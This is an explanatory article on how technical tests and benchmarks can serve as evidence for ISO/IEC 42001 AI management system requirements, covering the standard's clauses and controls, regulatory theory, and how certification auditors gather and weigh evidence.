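# Technical tests and benchmarks as evidence for AI management system requirements

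## What does an AI management system standard require?

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives, roles and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for such systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary international technical standards, published it in December 2023. An organisation of any size that provides or uses AI-based products or services can adopt the standard, and can then hire an independent certification body to audit and certify its management system.

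The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) without deviations. In March 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the ISO/IEC text without modification, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it.

### What a certificate covers

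Management system standards existed for other fields before they were written for AI. ISO 9001 covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. An auditor who certifies a kettle manufacturer under ISO 9001 is satisfied that the company sets quality objectives, checks whether it meets them and corrects what goes wrong, but has not assessed any particular kettle.

Since 2012 ISO has written these standards to a common template, the harmonized structure, which fixes the clause numbers, titles, core definitions and much of the text. Clause 9, for example, covers performance evaluation in all three standards, so a company that already runs an ISO/IEC 27001 system can extend its internal audits and management reviews to AI instead of building new ones. The drawback is that much of the text is general, and long stretches of ISO/IEC 42001 would read much the same in a standard on food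 safety.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body certifies the organisation. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, treats this as the standard's defining feature: it governs an organisation's processes, whereas the EU AI Act attaches duties to AI systems and to the companies that supply or deploy them. Certification bodies also follow different standards when certifying products and when certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that audit management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supplements it for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

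Under Clause 4.3, the organisation also determines the scope of its management system, which sets what the auditor will examine. The definitions allow "organisation" to mean one part of a larger entity, so a certificate can cover a single division of a group. The scope may include several AI systems, but none of them is certified individually.

### The seven clauses of requirements

Clauses 1 to 3 of the standard contain the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which are the sentences that use "shall". An organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

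Clause 4, on context, requires the company to determine its role with respect to its AI systems. It may be both the provider of the ranking software and a customer of the firm whose language model it builds on. It must also identify who has a stake in the software, such as job applicants, and decide which of their requirements it will address.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to establish an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

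Clause 6, on planning, is the longest. The company must design processes for assessing and treating AI risks, and another for assessing how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. That impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, an employer might use a system that ranks job applicants to reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

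Clause 7, on support, requires the company to determine what skills people need if their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have those skills, and keep evidence that they do. Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out the plans. It must conduct risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and keep the results.

Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires top management to review the management system at planned intervals, including trends in nonconformities, measurement results and audit results. Clause 10, on improvement, requires the company to correct faults, find their causes, check whether similar faults exist elsewhere, and then review whether the corrections worked.

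### Annex A and the statement of applicability

A catalogue of controls supports the clauses. The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, so both a written policy and a software filter count. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. The standard's table lists ten control objectives because the life-cycle group has two, though Dhiman and most other commentators count nine.

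| Group | Controls | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Put in place a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data resources an AI system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess potential effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Define verification and validation measures |
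| A.7 Data | 5 | Define a process for recording where data come from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure that use matches the intended uses |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners and suppliers |

An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. Under clause 6.1.3, it starts from its own risk assessment, selects ways of treating the risks, and determines every control that the treatment needs. It then compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which also justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

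An organisation can justify leaving out a control that is neither necessary according to its risk assessment nor required externally. A firm that only uses bought-in AI could give this reason for leaving out the control on documenting system design. Two certified organisations can therefore run quite different sets of controls, and a customer who sees only the certificates cannot tell which controls each one runs.

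Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. It is formally normative, but its wording is almost entirely "should" and "can", and an organisation need not justify ignoring parts of it. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, describes the life-cycle controls in a similar way, as constraining the process while leaving many details open.

### Conformity, effectiveness and performance

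ISO/IEC 42001 gives several ordinary words narrow meanings. A requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Conformity means fulfilling a requirement, and a nonconformity is a failure to do so. An audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. Either the organisation's own staff or outsiders may conduct it.

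Effectiveness, as distinct from conformity, is the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. It is measured against the organisation's own plan. A company may complete the activities without achieving the results, for example by holding every scheduled bias review and still shipping a biased product. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls work and to *consider* corrective action where they do not. A control that fails to reduce a risk is therefore not automatically a nonconformity, but failing to monitor it would be.

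Measurement means determining a value, and monitoring means determining the status of a system, process or activity. "Performance" is the most ambiguous term. It is defined as a measurable result, either quantitative or qualitative, and according to a note it can refer to the results of using AI systems or the results of the management system, depending on context. For example, the error rate of the ranking software is performance of the AI system, while the share of corrective actions that the company closes on time is performance of the management system. Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to evaluate "the performance and the effectiveness of the AI management system", so an accuracy score alone does not meet the requirement.

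### Who sets the thresholds

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a level of accuracy, fairness or robustness that an AI system must reach. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but lets the organisation decide where to draw the line. Clause 6.2 requires it to set AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". An annex suggests eleven optional objectives, including fairness, safety and privacy. Dhiman observes that context, contracts or, in the EU, law must determine what counts as "high" or "unacceptable" risk.

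The clearest illustration is in the guidance on monitoring. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition, like the original, gives the example of an organisation that chooses the F1 score as its metric and then establishes the value it expects its system to meet. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that the system finds:

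F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the ranking software marks applicants as suitable with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60. Its F1 score is 0.96 / 1.40, or about 0.69. The software would pass at a company with a threshold of 0.65 and fail at one with a threshold of 0.75, yet both companies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance recommends basing such thresholds on expert advice and on what interested parties expect relative to existing non-AI practice. If a system misses its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the performance requirements, among other things.

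A standard that covers many uses of AI can hardly set a single error limit, because a sensible limit depends on the use. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a technical report that reached its final draft in December 2025, contrasts a company that uses a simple regression to estimate disposable income for targeting advertisements with a bank that uses a large neural network to estimate it for housing loan decisions. Both estimate the same quantity, but a sensible error limit for one would be absurd for the other.

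This freedom has limits. Repeated risk assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and the AI policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, so thresholds in law or contract still bind. A threshold in the organisation's own documents can also bind it. The definition of a requirement does not depend on who stated it, and internal audits must check the organisation's own requirements for its management system as well as those of the standard. A test result below the organisation's own threshold may therefore indicate a nonconformity, depending on what its documents commit it to do when a result falls short.

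In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article for privacy professionals, Davies calls the standard light on detail. This suits organisations that already have their own framework but disappoints those that hoped for a ready-made one.

### Where the standard already calls for measurement

Five provisions come closest to requiring technical tests. Clause 9.1 is the only one that no organisation can exclude. It requires the organisation to decide for itself what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and evaluate the results. The methods must ensure valid results, and the organisation must keep evidence of the results.

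Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements; validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Only Annex B mentions evaluating the system against those criteria, and it does so as a recommendation. Annex B also recommends choosing test data that represent the intended domain of use, and documenting the circumstances, such as poor image resolution or background noise, in which a result below target may be excused. Control A.6.2.5, on deployment, goes further and requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before release. The guidance's examples of these include passed tests, performance targets and management sign-offs.

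Under control A.6.2.6, the organisation must define what the system's ongoing operation needs after release, including performance monitoring. According to the guidance, testing before release is not enough because some systems keep learning from production data, and even a system that never changes can perform worse as the production data drift. The guidance also recommends that assessments resemble real operation as closely as possible, and says some call for deliberately feeding the system erroneous data.

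Control A.7.4, on data quality, is the control that most directly requires a result. The organisation must define quality requirements for its data and ensure that the data used to develop and operate the AI system meet them, which it can only know by checking the data.

### Tests and benchmarks

A test is a procedure that determines a property of an AI system, its model or its data by running or examining it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a specification that adapts general software-testing standards to AI, uses a similarly broad definition that includes static testing, in which the tester inspects an item without running it. Tests in this sense include reviewing a dataset for missing groups of applicants and running the ranking software on last year's applications to count its errors.

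A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. One example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. ISO texts use the word more broadly. The ISO/IEC report on benchmarking collected 14 definitions from ISO's terminology database and adopted "reference point against which comparisons can be made". By that definition, the company's own F1 threshold of 0.65 is a benchmark, though machine-learning researchers would not call it one.

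A benchmark is one way to test a system, but many tests involve no benchmark. The company's check on last year's applications uses its own data for its own purpose. Unlike a public benchmark, which ranks competing systems on tasks that someone else chose, it produces no ranking. The ISO/IEC report notes that organisations can use benchmarks within the controls of an AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 neither requires nor forbids this.

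Technical tests and benchmarks cannot assess some of the risks that a management system must address. Under the ISO/IEC testing specification, testers start from a list of risks and choose tests that address them, but some risks will have no matching test. The specification gives the example of a shortage of trained program designers, which is a matter of competence and falls under Clause 7.2 of the management system standard.

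## Why can these requirements not be tested directly?

Running the ranking software would not show whether its designers are well trained. Many other requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 also cannot be tested directly, though for different reasons, and for some of them a test result is still useful evidence.

### Requirements about people and processes

A test result is not evidence about a requirement if it would be the same whether or not the organisation met that requirement. For example, clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities. If nobody at the company selling the ranking software has the authority to withdraw it, the company fails to meet the clause. The software's F1 score is 0.69, and it would still be 0.69 if the company gave someone that authority.

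*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposed method for assessing AI that controls physical equipment, starts from the auditor's finding on whether the organisation conforms and adds a separate diagnosis of the system, which does not change the finding. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Assessors who use the catalogue collect technical and operational data about one system under six headings, such as fairness and reliability, and use the data to argue that the system meets the criteria. Tests suit this work because the criteria describe the system.

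Automated checks have the same limit. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automated checks for the EU AI Act's technical requirements on high-risk AI systems. The checks run as a developer builds, releases and operates a system. Paul and Nandy left out the Act's duty to have a quality management system, which they class as "process, not pipeline". This duty is the Act's closest equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001.

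### Words that leave the level open

Control A.6.2.5 uses the word "appropriate" for the requirements on deployment. A tester cannot check a system against that word until someone at the organisation has turned it into a number.

The EU AI Act has the same difficulty, since it requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness. Paul and Nandy propose that the company deploying a system calculate its pass mark for robustness openly:

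pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is the loss the deploying company declares acceptable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. Suppose the provider claimed that its system resists 95% of attacks and the floor is 90%. If the company tolerates a drop of 3 points, the pass mark is 92%. If it tolerates 5 points, the pass mark is 90%, and a system that resists 91% of attacks passes instead of failing. Paul and Nandy accept that the choice of tolerated drop is still subjective, but the formula puts it on record, where an assessor can dispute it.

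The organisation must also choose what to measure. For "possible biases" in generated text, Paul and Nandy picked eight measurable features, such as how often the system hedges and how strongly it recommends something, and tested whether they varied with the user's apparent age, income, region or gender. They say these features will miss other biases. The ranking company would face a similar choice. It could require its software to shortlist equal shares of men and women, or to make the same number of errors about each, and the software might pass one test and fail the other.

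Some qualities are hard to express as measurable criteria. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, recommends writing verifiable requirements, which forces teams to define acceptance criteria, but notes that some requirements, such as human-centred values, may not be easy to validate quantitatively. NIST's *Outline: Proposed Zero Draft Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes criteria that a given kind of test cannot address even in principle from criteria that are testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice. It concludes that organisations need governance processes to choose among the approaches.

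### Duties that continue after the test

The duty to assess risks under clause 8.2 keeps recurring, whereas a test describes a system on the day someone runs it.

One of Paul and Nandy's two case studies shows how quickly such a description can go out of date. The system was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field, drawing its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents. Its operator rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the risks, and the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. A test report from the first week would have been accurate at the time but badly misleading by the sixth. The operator also edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times in eight weeks, and none of the edits led to a compliance review.

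Repeating the test would have revealed the rise, so a dated series of results is better evidence than a single result. But even a series does not show that anyone read the results. A single test also cannot establish that a corrective action under clause 10 has worked. If the ranking software passes the day after a repair, the symptom has gone, but the company may not have removed the cause.

### Good results with other causes

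A badly governed company can still get a good test result, sometimes by luck. Suppose the ranking software gets one applicant in ten wrong, and the company tests it on 20 past applications. The chance of a perfect score is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A better-run company would have used more cases, which would make a perfect score by luck less likely.

A good test result may also be due to a supplier. If the ranking company builds on another firm's language model and that firm releases a better one, the ranking software may improve without any change in the company's governance. In the chatbot case, the provider of the underlying model had supplied the summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires, so that check passed. But the operator had trained the model further on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs written by experts, and could name the source of only 67% of them.

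*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the same problem in environmental policy. Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. The state later reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions and partly credited the law. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states without a comparable programme, so the fall alone could not show how much the planning had contributed.

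Bad results are also ambiguous, because a company that looks hard for faults will find more of them than one that barely looks, and will therefore report worse results.

### Three groups of requirements

The more closely a requirement is tied to a property of the system or its data, the more evidence a test result can provide for it. The table sorts some of the main requirements on that basis.

| Value of a test result | Requirements | What the result can show | What remains to be shown |
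|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4); data quality (A.7.4) | The organisation ran the check, and the system or data met the stated criteria or missed them | Whether the criteria suit the use |
| Indirect evidence | Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2); monitoring (9.1, A.6.2.6); corrective action (10.2) | A weakness, a trend, or a change after a repair | Whether anyone used the result to decide or act |
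| Almost no evidence | Leadership (5.1); allocation of authority (5.3); awareness (7.3) | Very little | What people know, decide and have the power to do |

Data quality is the clearest case of direct evidence, because the requirement concerns the data themselves. If the ranking company requires that no more than 2% of its application records lack a work history, it can count the records to check whether they meet that limit. For verification and validation, a test report is direct evidence even if the system fails, because the report still shows that the company tested it. The report alone does not show that the company defined its measures and criteria in advance, as A.6.2.4 requires, but a dated test plan would.

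A bad test result is much stronger evidence about a risk assessment than a good one, because a system might pass even if its operator had assessed no risks. The chatbot's operator kept a register of 14 risks, but none covered the model's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it had acquired in the further training. A test that uncovers such an ability counts against the risk assessment.

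For monitoring, a stored test result is arguably direct evidence, because it helps to meet the record-keeping duty in clause 9.1. But it does not show that the organisation chose suitable methods. The chatbot's operator had staff review 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which would have produced a record every day. Paul and Nandy found that this sample was far too small to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. An auditor could use the records to confirm that monitoring took place, but would still have to judge whether it was adequate.

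Test results are weakest as evidence of leadership. A good score probably provides some evidence of good leadership, since well-led companies may build better systems, but money, talent and a good supplier also raise scores. An auditor can learn about leadership far more easily by reading the minutes and interviewing managers. Technical tests are also weak evidence of staff awareness. A company could quiz its staff on the AI policy, but that would test the staff, not an AI system.

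Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reach a compatible division from a different starting point. They ask which rules a computer can enforce while an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through other software, is working. For each rule, they consider whether anyone can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether an intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk, and whether someone can later reconstruct from logs whether the rule held. A spending limit meets all four criteria. Rules whose meaning is contested or depends heavily on context are not clear enough, and Koch and Wellbrock assign them to governance boards and human reviewers. They consider an automated check on such a rule misplaced, however well it is engineered. Their method sorts rules by where to enforce them, not by what a test result proves, but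 it also leaves some rules to human judgement.

### Why anyone writes requirements like these

The theory behind standards that govern management instead of results predates modern AI. Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules govern acting by prescribing equipment or methods. Performance-based rules govern output by setting a result that firms must reach. Management-based rules govern planning. They require firms to study their own risks, write procedures, monitor them and correct faults, but let firms choose the measures.

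Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator should set performance rules if it can easily measure outputs, and can prescribe methods if firms are very similar and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based regulation when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely, because the firms then know much more about their risks than the regulator does.

Food safety was one of their examples. US meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so one sample may miss it. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant identifies the hazards at every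 stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, checks that the limits are met and acts when one is not. The plant chooses the limits itself, much as the ranking company chooses its F1 threshold.

Chemical accidents were an even harder case. No laboratory test existed for the safe handling of chemicals, and accidents were rare enough that a dangerous plant could go years without one.

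In the food programme, conformity was poor but the outcome improved. In 2000–01 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet the prevalence of *Salmonella* in the meat it sampled fell by roughly 10% to 60% from earlier levels, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, and the 47 plants were fewer than 1% of those the department inspected. Still, the figures are a reason to collect both records of conformity and measurements of results, and to keep them separate.

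*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends the theory to AI, arguing that a flexible "leash" will work better than fixed "guardrails". *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Society for Risk Analysis press release on the article, attributes this to AI being too varied for prescriptive rules. The article adds that a leash protects others only while a person keeps a firm grip on it.

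AI fits the theory imperfectly. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so no regulator enforces it unless a law or contract says otherwise. AI systems differ widely, but some of their outputs are easy to measure. The ranking company can test its software on last year's applications in an afternoon, whereas nobody can cause a year of chemical accidents to test a plant's safety. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators can combine instruments when only some parts of a problem are measurable. By their reasoning, the measurable parts of AI risk call for performance tests alongside the management system.

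### Power's critique of auditing

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known sceptical account of this kind of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not observe all the teaching or treatment, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling quality. Power called this the "control of control". An auditor who works this way learns whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing its surgeons, but may learn little about how well they operate.

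Power described two ways this can go wrong. An organisation may satisfy the auditors through a separate compliance office while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may reshape the work, as people come to favour whatever leaves a good record. At the ranking company, the first would mean that bias reviews take place on schedule but the engineers never hear about them. The second might mean that engineers spend their time on faults that are easy to document.

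US seafood inspection illustrates Power's point. Coglianese and Lazer report that inspectors visited each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. Firms also had little reason to list a hazard that an inspector was unlikely to notice, especially if it was expensive to fix.

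Power's argument explains how an audit can lose touch with the activity it is meant to check, but it does not establish how often this happens. The fall in *Salmonella* suggests that a management system can coincide with better results even when its paperwork is poor. Critics also questioned how the effects he described persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) points to his later answer, a model of the audit trail as a formative process, in which producing records for an auditor helps to shape the organisation that produces them. Test reports are records too, so adding them to an audit does not automatically avoid the problem, but they do provide evidence about the AI system itself.

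### The dispute over open requirements

The main defence of open wording is that ISO/IEC wrote a single text that has to suit everyone from sole traders to corporations and public authorities. The introduction says that the document deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes so that each organisation can combine it with other frameworks and its own experience. Fixed limits would also quickly go out of date. Coglianese and Lazer make the related economic point that uniform performance rules demand too much of some firms and too little of others.

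Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while deploying a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in its particular setting. He says certification establishes whether the organisation followed the right procedures, but the public needs to know whether a specific system may run in a specific setting. No actual case is needed to show that this gap is possible, because a company can conform with a weak threshold where no law, contract or commitment of its own demands a stricter one.

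Saparning proposes requiring a licence for each deployment. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, including risk and human control, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold. A regulator would set the thresholds for each jurisdiction and field of use, so companies could not choose their own pass marks. The regulator would have more authority than the company, but it would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable in a hospital or a recruitment office, and justify its thresholds, while knowing less about the system.

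There is not yet enough experience to settle the dispute. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, notes that evidence on the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 remains limited because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Meanwhile, open wording makes the auditor's work harder. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the conditions that make it hard to prescribe methods or results also make it hard to define good management. An auditor at the ranking company has no official figure to compare with its threshold of 0.65, so the auditor must judge whether the company's reasons for choosing that threshold are good enough.

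## How do certification auditors gather evidence, and how reliable is it?

An auditor deciding whether a company had good reasons for a threshold of 0.65 follows the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which predate AI auditing. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces most of that standard's clauses alongside the additions ISO/IEC 42006 makes for AI.

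ISO 19011 gives general guidance on auditing, and its current edition dates from 2026. According to the draft of that edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), some clauses "do not readily lend themselves to audit" by comparing criteria with a written procedure. In those cases, auditors should use professional judgement to decide whether the organisation has met the clause's intent.

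### From application to stage 1

The company that sells the ranking software first applies to a certification body. It describes the scope it wants certified, its processes and any outsourced work, and names any consultant who helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it has people competent to audit this client, and may decline the application. If it accepts, the two sign a legally enforceable agreement and the body plans a three-year programme of audits.

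Certification bodies may not offer management system consultancy, and should wait two years before certifying a system they have internally audited. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management, and from running internal audits for those clients under another name. They may hire individual outside auditors but may not outsource the audit to another firm.

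In stage 1, the auditors review the design of the management system by reading the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They report whether the client is ready for stage 2. They must also point out any weakness that could become a nonconformity at stage 2, and allow for the time the client needs to deal with it. This helps the client improve, but it also means the auditors see the system at stage 2 just after the client has prepared it for them.

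### Stage 2

At stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit criteria include the client's own processes and documentation as well as the standard, so certification auditors, like internal auditors, can hold the ranking company to its own F1 threshold. According to NABCB's checklist, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the client has achieved its AI objectives, and they need a measurement to do this when an objective is numerical.

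Auditors must use interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. Audit evidence is records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. ISO's draft advises auditors to ask whether information is complete, correct, consistent with related documents and up to date. If an engineer says the team always tests for bias, the auditor can ask for the test records of the last few releases, and the statement is weak evidence if those records do not exist.

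The same draft suggests that auditors assess leadership by interviewing top managers to find out whether they understand the subject, asking staff how involved those managers are, and looking at the objectives they have set and the resources they have provided. An interview can reveal, for instance, that the manager with formal authority to withdraw the ranking software does not know they have it.

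### Following one risk through the records

Suppose the ranking company's risk register lists the risk that the software will overlook suitable applicants who took a career break. An auditor can choose that entry and ask for every record that followed from it.

| Record | What the company wrote | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register (6.1.2, 8.2) | The risk, its owner and a decision to reduce it | Whether the owner knows about it, and when someone last reviewed it |
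| Test plan (A.6.2.4), 2 March | Compare recall for applicants with and without a break; the gap may be at most 5 points | Who chose 5 points, and why |
| Test report, 9 March | Recall is 0.48 with a break and 0.62 without, a gap of 14 points | Whether the version tested is the version intended for release |
| Release decision (A.6.2.5), 10 March and 2 April | Postponed; approved after a retest showed a gap of 4 points | Whether the person who signed had the authority, and whether the retest used new applications |
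| Follow-up (A.6.2.6, 10.2), June | Monthly monitoring shows a gap of 7 points | Whether anyone looked for the cause and checked that the repair worked |

Much of the test report's value comes from comparing it with related records. If the plan is dated after the result, the company may have chosen the limit to fit it. If the version numbers differ, the report describes software that customers do not use. If nobody acted on the June figure, the company measured the risk without managing it.

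The retest shows how much can depend on the auditor's skill. Suppose it included 1,000 suitable applicants, of whom 140 had taken a break, and recall was 0.58 for them and 0.62 for the others. The measured gap is 4 points, but because the smaller group has so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 13 points. The company met its written limit, so the auditor would probably record conformity. A statistician would add that the true gap could still be well above 5 points.

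Auditors cannot uncover a risk that the company never wrote down by tracing recorded risks forwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certified organisation's risk assessment under clause 6.1.2 must at least record that its system takes actions. To find missing risks, auditors can start from a complaint or an incident and look for the entry that should have anticipated it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant parts of the management system.

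### Whether auditors must run tests themselves

Auditors may rely on the client's tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 says that the methods for obtaining information include, "but are not limited to", interviews, observation and review of records, so auditors can run tests themselves but don't have to. NABCB's checklist lists no extra method for AI. ISO's draft treats measurement results as one possible source of information, together with the client's procedures for controlling sampling and measurement.

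An auditor can ask to watch the company repeat a test from its files, which takes more work than reading a report but less than designing a new test. If the engineers can find the right version and data, and the score comes out close to the recorded one, the auditor has evidence about both the report and the process behind it. This would not show that the test was a good choice.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also prohibits certified clients from putting the certification body's mark on laboratory test reports, since a reader could take the mark as approval of the result.

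### Nonconformities and the decision

When auditors find a nonconformity, they must record it against a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. They may not downgrade it to an opportunity for improvement. They also may not suggest its cause or solution, because that would amount to consultancy.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and is otherwise minor. One missing test plan at the ranking company would probably be minor. If none of its last ten releases had a plan, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the company controls its releases at all and could call the nonconformity major.

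Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified company may still have known minor faults.

People who did not take part in the audit make the final certification decision. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a customer can at least ask the company for that version. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services.

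### After the certificate

The certification body returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they must include the client's internal audits and management review, its response to earlier nonconformities, its handling of complaints, and any changes. In the third year, the body evaluates all the requirements again in a recertification audit. It may also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

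Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, announced its certification in November 2024, for four AI services including Amazon Bedrock, and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. "No findings" means that the auditors recorded no nonconformity in what they examined, not that they found the models free of faults.

Annual visits are infrequent for software that changes every week. A surveillance audit could easily have missed the six weeks in which the chatbot in Paul and Nandy's case study got worse. Between visits, a client must promptly report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not a new AI model. According to NABCB's checklist, ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring certification bodies to adapt their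 surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify the programme they choose.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its certificate. Certification bodies must now comply with it to offer accredited certification, according to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a page from BSI, the British standards body, which also certifies organisations.

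Each auditor needs education equivalent to a university degree and at least 24 hours of relevant training. They also need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems. Within the past five years, they must have completed ten audit days or three full management system audits. Every team member must understand AI concepts, the AI life cycle and the client's line of business. Other knowledge may be spread across the team, including risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development and all 38 controls in Annex A.

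A team leader must have gained experience in audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so that standard accepts at least three ISO/IEC 27001 information security audits instead until the end of 2027.

These requirements are reasonable for a new profession, but they do not guarantee that anyone on the audit team can judge a technical test. Someone with three years in data protection and one year around AI products could qualify without ever having designed a test. An experienced security auditor will know how to check who approved a release, but may not notice that 140 applicants are too few to show that a 5-point limit has been met. The certification body can add a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert may not act as an auditor.

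### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 has a normative annex on audit time. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives time estimates that it attributes to the standard. The estimates depend on the client's role and on how many people work on its AI.

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
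| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Contractors and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, starts from a similar base time, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. The certification body may divide the days among its auditors but may not reduce the calculated total.

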